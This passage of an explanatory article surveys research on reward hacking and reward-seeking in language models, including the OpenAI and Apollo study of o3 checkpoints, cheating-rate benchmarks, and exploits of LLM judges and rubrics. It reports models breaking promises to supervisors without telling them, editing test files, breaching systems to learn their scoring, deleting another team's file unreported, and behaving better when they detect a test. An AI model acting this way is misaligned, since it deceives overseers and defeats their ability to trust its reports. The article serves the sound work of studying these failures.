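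The notes to an imaginary reviewer are better evidence about normal runs, because nobody had set out to produce them. They show that a habit can spread from one kind of environment to others, though this habit was far less serious than deception. Anthropic later investigated the July incidents and found no single root cause. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in newer models, which it tentatively attributed to better training environments. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both findings are consistent with the idea that repairing environments helps, but the companies changed many other things at the same time.

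The Opus results also support the view that hacking teaches a model to chase scores in settings that look like graded tasks, without making it generally malicious. Nolan reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, similarly described the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face as seeking a score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. The 2025 model fits this view less well, because it lied about its goals when a user simply asked about them.

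Even if the behaviour is confined in this way, the settings that trigger it are common. Programming agents routinely work with tests, and the Claude models in the July incidents were trying to solve a graded exercise when they reached real systems. A safety test with no visible grader could miss the problem, as the automated audit of the Opus model did.

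## OpenAI o3: learning what the grader rewards

The Claude Opus model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments pursued high scores mainly when a task seemed to have a grader. It may have been acting on beliefs about what the grader rewarded, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, published a method that changes a model's beliefs about its grader and measures how its behaviour changes. They tested it on unfinished versions of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

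### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a verifier in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in everyday use. The definition covers models that seek a high score for its own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding modification.

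A model can hack without seeking reward. If training rewards a line of code that skips difficult tests, the model may learn to add that line habitually, without representing a grader. A model that does seek reward may still write a correct program because it predicts that hidden tests would catch an incorrect one.

Reward-seeking becomes visible when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes how a late version of o3 responded to a request for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

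A reward-seeking model also has a reason to find out how its grader works. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test, and METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how they were being scored.

When the grader's tests check exactly what the user needs, a model whose goal is to complete the task and one whose goal is to get a high grade write the same program and earn the same reward. Training then doesn't favor either goal, and more tasks of the same kind won't change that.

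On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They therefore took some of those actions without mentioning the grader, so their written reasoning is only partial evidence of reward-seeking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model follows the grader's preference by stating that preference in the prompt, although a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise the experiment. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected the real graders to reward that choice.

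Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on invented documents, as Anthropic had done to teach a model about hacks. For each false claim, they generated about 4,600 documents that treated it as fact. The documents described what someone rewarded or preferred, but never showed an AI model acting on that preference, because the trained model might have imitated the behavior.

The first claims concerned harmless choices of Python style. For example, a programmer can build a list in one line, with a list comprehension:

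```
squares = [n * n for n in numbers]
```

or with a loop:

```
squares = []
for n in numbers:
    squares.append(n * n)
```

The other two choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program fail.

Training only on documents about the grader would give an ambiguous result, because a model may infer that users also like the comprehensions the grader rewards, and write them to please users. Something similar happened in an early experiment with a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents saying that EU law required comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and began writing comprehensions.

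So the team trained copies of the model on documents in which the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In a second copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. For other pairs of copies, the team replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it.

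### Calculating the grader gap

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model produces feature $f$ when the grader $G$ wants it and the other authority $D$ wants the opposite. The grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points toward what the grader rewards. If both write them 60% of the time, the gap is zero, so a general tendency to write comprehensions doesn't count as reward-seeking.

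Suppose a model follows the grader in a share $g$ of cases and the other authority in a share $d$, and otherwise writes comprehensions with probability $h$. The two rates are then $g+(1-g-d)h$ and $d+(1-g-d)h$, so the gap between them is $g-d$. A gap of zero can therefore mean that the model follows neither authority or that it follows them equally often.

Percentage points also understate changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. To compare changes across several style choices, the team used the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate $R$ are $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, rates of 99% and 90% differ by 2.40, while rates of 70% and 30% differ by only 1.69.

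### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run intended to improve o3's capabilities. None had received safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model favoured the grader over users, leadership and EU law, by wider margins at the late checkpoints than at the early ones. The gaps in pairs without the grader stayed small and changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

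That comparison is weaker evidence against another explanation, that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better. Better learning could widen an existing preference for the grader, but it would leave the gap between users and EU law near zero if the model had no preference between them. The team examined this and several other explanations separately and concluded that none could adequately explain the trend.

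The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on ordinary agentic programming and on tasks with an ethical dilemma. The team doesn't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in those settings.

### Honesty depended on the grader

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

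In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a transcript the team selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning included a reminder that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then a statement that its grade usually depended on passing tests. The checkpoint then made a promise and broke it without telling the user.

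Training on documents that said the grader rewarded completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke the promise. Most of the gap came from the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model much more honest. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint even appeared more honest than the early one. A developer who tested both checkpoints where honesty was obviously being graded could easily conclude that training had improved the model's character.

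A second test pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Testing the method on known cases

Nobody knows o3's aims in advance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The team attributes this to that model's training, since the original GPT-OSS already tended to favour the grader, but the result could also be due to a weakness in the method.

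A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on programming tasks, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately noticed that GPT-OSS learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

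The invented documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why the hacking models also changed their Python style to suit the grader. This is good evidence that learning to hack made GPT-OSS more inclined to do what graders reward, though it already had some of that inclination.

### Limits of the o3 result

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family. The checkpoints were intermediate versions without safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were also short and simple compared with the work that agents now do.

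Fine-tuning on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. Both sets of honesty documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting point, probably because they made promises more salient in general. The team also had to adjust its recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

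That ambiguity affects the first attempt to repeat the study on another model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The result is plausible, since the released Olmo 3 models also took no shortcuts on the train puzzles. But this was a course project, and it doesn't show whether Olmo differs from o3 or the method worked less well on Olmo.

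Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that awareness of the grader had some effect on the model's behaviour, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

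### Finding the cause in training

The variety of training tasks may be one reason Olmo and o3 differ. A trick such as skipping tests earns reward only in certain environments, while working out what the grader rewards can help in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the initial rate multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor. The idea is a hypothesis about real training, and nobody has shown that it explains o3.

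The o3 study measured how much a trait grew but did not identify which part of training caused the growth. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a method for finding the cause, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It mathematically describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure each one. Apollo developed the method with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, and they tested it on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups.

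An invented example shows why the cause matters. Suppose responses that mention a grader pass 60% of the time and other responses pass 50%. Mentions of the grader will tend to spread, even if thinking about the grader doesn't help. The responses that mention it may simply be longer, and longer responses may pass more often whether or not they mention a grader. In that case, penalizing mentions of the grader would leave the real cause in place, and might teach the model to think about the grader without mentioning it. Moya and colleagues' division of hack growth into leakage and hack bias served a similar purpose for one trait.

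### Why the newest models cheat less

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than their rivals, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

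The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with others from the same test that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
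| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures compare developers, not one developer's models over time, but other evidence suggests that OpenAI's rate has fallen. However, in June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These tests differed from Gray Swan's, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

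A lower cheating rate could mean that models have better aims, because a model that aims to do the task as intended has no reason to cheat. Developers have repaired many of the environments that rewarded the coding hacks described earlier. The lower rate could also come from reward-seeking models that stop cheating wherever they predict that the grader will penalise it. If one model cheats in 1% of all tasks, and another cheats in 1% of tasks that look like tests and 40% of other tasks, both will have a 1% cheating rate on a test that the second model recognises. The late o3 checkpoint's 9% rate of broken promises shows how good a reward-seeking model can look when it predicts that honesty will earn the reward.

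peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found signs of both explanations in a small experiment that the author calls very tentative. It used an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without a line in the prompt that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
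| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less even without the line, which is consistent with its aims having improved. But the line reduced its cheating by 27 points, compared with 4 for the older model, so the newer model was much more sensitive to a hint about what was being measured. It may also have recognised some tests without the hint. On a separate programming task with a real flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 still cheated by doing extra work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailoring its code to the test cases.

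## Rubrics and model judges for open-ended tasks

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing essays, have no exact check. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks without human rankings, developers have a second language model judge the responses. The judge compares each response with a reference answer or scores it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

### Where human judgement enters

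| Reward | What people usually decide | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The right answer or tests, and the rule for passing | Nothing |
| Reference comparison | The reference answer | Whether a response means the same thing |
| Rubric | Which criteria matter, and how much | Whether a response meets each one |
| Preference ranking | Which response is better, pair by pair | How those choices extend to new responses |

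With an exact check, people make all their judgements before training starts, whereas with rankings they judge whole responses without having to say why one is better. A rubric makes the reasons explicit, although in practice a model often writes the rubric too, and people choose only the model's instructions and the source material.

### Comparing answers with a reference

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that a rule can check the answers to only about 60% of mathematics questions and 45% of questions across many subjects. They took college exam questions in fields such as medicine, law and economics, removed the multiple-choice options and kept the expert's answer as a reference. They gave a judge model the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and the model classified the two answers as matching or not.

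They also tried a softer reward equal to the judge's probability that the answers matched, so a probability of 70% earned the response 0.7. They first used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 160,000 of its verdicts. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with different rewards.

| Training | Exam questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
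| None | 15.0% | 43.4% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Rule: does the response contain the reference? | 24.2% | 57.2% |
| Small judge, yes or no | 27.3% | 62.5% |
| Small judge, probability | 31.2% | 62.2% |

With two other policy-gradient algorithms, the small judge's best lead over the rule on exam questions was about 4 points instead of 7. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions widened the gap, as accuracy on exam questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge.

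However, the small judge had learned from Qwen2.5-72B, which also graded the test answers. Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). That is reassuring for ordinary answers, but a policy in training may produce very unusual ones.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some of the same researchers at Tencent saw this happen in one of their training runs. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, again Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) then gave such responses to a range of judges, along with the real questions and reference answers. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on the exam questions.

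| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 49.7% | 76.8% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A colon | 49.2% | 77.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0% | 73.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5% | 59.8% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

These judges are old by now, and o1 and Claude were already much harder to fool than the others. But larger judges were not necessarily harder to fool. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 9% of the empty responses on average, while the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 51%. Having the judge reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot.

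The small judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* almost never accepted empty responses on the exam questions it had trained on. On a different set of questions, it accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained a better judge by adding 20,000 training examples in which the response was only a solution's opening sentence and the right verdict was "no". The new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the empty responses on the exam questions and still agreed closely with human graders on real answers.

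### A medical question and its rubric

A reference answer works less well when a good response has to do several things. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

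GPT-4o turned this reference into seven criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here are three invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends 150 mEq, but doesn't explain why it reduced the dose. Answer B skips the calculation, recommends 150 mEq and says that a full correction would be risky. Answer C does the calculation, warns about overcorrection and then recommends all 780 mEq anyway.

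| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
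| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | **0.64** | **0.49** | **0.55** |

Answer C gives a dose five times too high and still earns more than B, which gives the right one. If GRPO compared these three answers, whose mean reward is 0.56, it would make B much less likely and C only slightly less likely. A developer could avoid this by giving zero to any answer with the wrong dose, but would have to write a similar rule for every question.

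Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and had it choose a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, perhaps because a judge can treat one criterion as decisive.

### What rubrics added

"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's 1–10 scores with no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the relative gain was up to 7%.

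A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows where the improvement came from.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| 1–10 score, judge sees only the response | 23.9% |
| 1–10 score, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

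Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. So expert knowledge of what a good answer contains seems to matter more than the checklist format. Rubrics written by physicians and by a model worked about equally well, as long as the model had a reference to work from.

The results don't show that rubrics beat RLHF, because the team did not train a policy on human rankings for comparison. The team also tested the judges on pairs of answers, one approved by practitioners and the other a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored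 well on the test. The gain on GPQA is smaller, but it is more reliable evidence because each question has one correct option.

### Checklists and self-verification

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric rewards on instructions that a program can also check, to measure how much performance drops when a judge replaces the program. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A judge model answered each question, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers.

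Splitting the judge's verdict into several yes-or-no questions makes the reward less noisy. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of $K$ independent verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.036 for seven questions. The noise falls less if the judge tends to make the same mistake on several questions. The disadvantage of averaging is that a response that misses one requirement in seven has failed the task but still receives a reward of 0.86.

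Cohere's Command R7B started with an IFEval score of 73.9. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, training raised the score to 84.2 using checklists and 80.8 using a single verdict on the whole response. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 85.0 with checklists and 85.6 with a single verdict, so checklists seem to help mainly when the judge is weak. Training with exact checks raised the score to 88.9.

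Using a model to write the criteria lowered the score more than using one to apply them. Exact checks had reached a score of 87.2 at an earlier point in training. The larger judge reached 86.6 when its checklist contained the true constraints, but only 84.0 with a checklist written by DeepSeek-R1.

Dash and colleagues then had the model judge its own answers. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. The same weights wrote the answers and graded them, so training could raise the reward by making the grading more lenient. The team calls this always-yes collapse, and used three measures to prevent it:

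- The model also practised judging, both on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent answers when repeated votes were clear enough.
- It voted up to eight times on each checklist question.
- Training penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one question.

With all three, the score reached 77.0 after 100 steps. When a frozen copy of the starting model acted as the judge, the score did not improve, even after 200 steps. Self-verification can therefore work, but here it depended on correct verdicts from outside the model. As with Tülu 3, a higher IFEval score doesn't mean the answers were good in other respects.

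### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), which shares several authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, studies how policies exploit this kind of reward. It separates two problems. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even though the judge applies it correctly.

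To measure the first problem, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models graded the same responses. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied but all three panel models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, also scored highest on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

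Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the responses never made, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A better judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the panel compared answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS 120B with the original model's. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

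Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding faults or getting the facts right. Rubric writers can easily list the points a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A comparison by doctors would be more convincing, because the panel consists of language models with their own biases. The team also ran each training set-up only once.

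They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

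Other researchers have since proposed ways to study or reduce the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see exactly when a policy began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Developers can also keep exact checks where they exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either alone.

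### Training for beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which used written criteria to train 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness. These traits are much less definite than a good medical answer. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested them in 12 fields, such as law, engineering and health. Each conversation had its own criteria for what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. Training rewarded the desired behaviour, though OpenAI did not say which model graded the responses.

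These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mixture for reinforcement learning. A comparison model trained on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of compute. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty, health advice and similar qualities, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

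The gains also carried over to new fields. A model whose extra conversations were all about health beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, it scored 40.0% for avoiding reward hacking, while the comparison model scored 13.6%. Anthropic had found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could make a model worse in unrelated ways, and improvements seem to spread in the same way.

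The trait-based reward appears to have caused the gain. When the team kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, versus seven with the trait criteria. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, but the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only prompts that neither model refused.

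Results were less impressive in a separate measurement on impossible programming tasks, where the model trained on all the fields misbehaved 47.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the comparison model. The published error bars cover differences between test samples, but not between training runs. The trait-trained model also gained 7 points on a software repair benchmark. That gain is hard to attribute to training on fairness and honesty, so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

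The study is good evidence that rewards without an exact check can change behaviour far beyond the tasks used in training. It is weaker evidence that the model acquired the values themselves, since the late o3 checkpoint in OpenAI and Apollo's study also became much more honest when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. The smaller gain could mean that some of the improvement depends on recognising a test, or that these tests measure different things.

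### Are these rewards still verifiable?

Gunjal and colleagues describe an exact check as a rubric with a single criterion. The formula allows this, but that doesn't make every rubric verifiable. A stricter test of verifiability is whether someone could show that a verdict was wrong without just offering another opinion.

Exact checks pass this test, and so do most comparisons with a reference answer, because informed people will usually agree on whether two short answers mean the same thing, even if the judge gets it wrong. Rubrics pass only in part, which makes a rubric reward closer to a reward model with written instructions than to an exact check. Anyone can confirm that an answer recommends 150 mEq, but whether a response shows enough concern for fairness is a matter of opinion. The total score is even less verifiable, since no fact about medicine makes 0.64 the right score for answer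 A.

Written rubrics still have the advantage that people can read and edit them. Anyone who reads the bicarbonate rubric can see that the dose counts for less than a fifth of the score, and can change the weight. A reward model trained on rankings has no written criteria to inspect. To find out what two of OpenAI's reward models had learned, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, had to train another model to write rubrics that reproduced their choices. According to one of these rubrics, a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences favoured concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" and tended to accept the user's premise. A third reward model, for web design, preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. These descriptions are incomplete, since the rubrics for the model based on ordinary users' preferences matched only about 76% of its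 choices.

A rubric still depends on a judge that is itself a trained network, so a policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted a colon as an answer, though no written criterion called for this. Readable criteria help most when the rubric has left something out, because a developer who notices that answers are getting longer and less accurate can add a criterion. Sodhi and colleagues caution, however, that nobody yet knows how reliably such edits change the trained model as intended. Readable criteria help much less with the judge's own errors, because the judge can give credit to answers that don't meet even a clear criterion.
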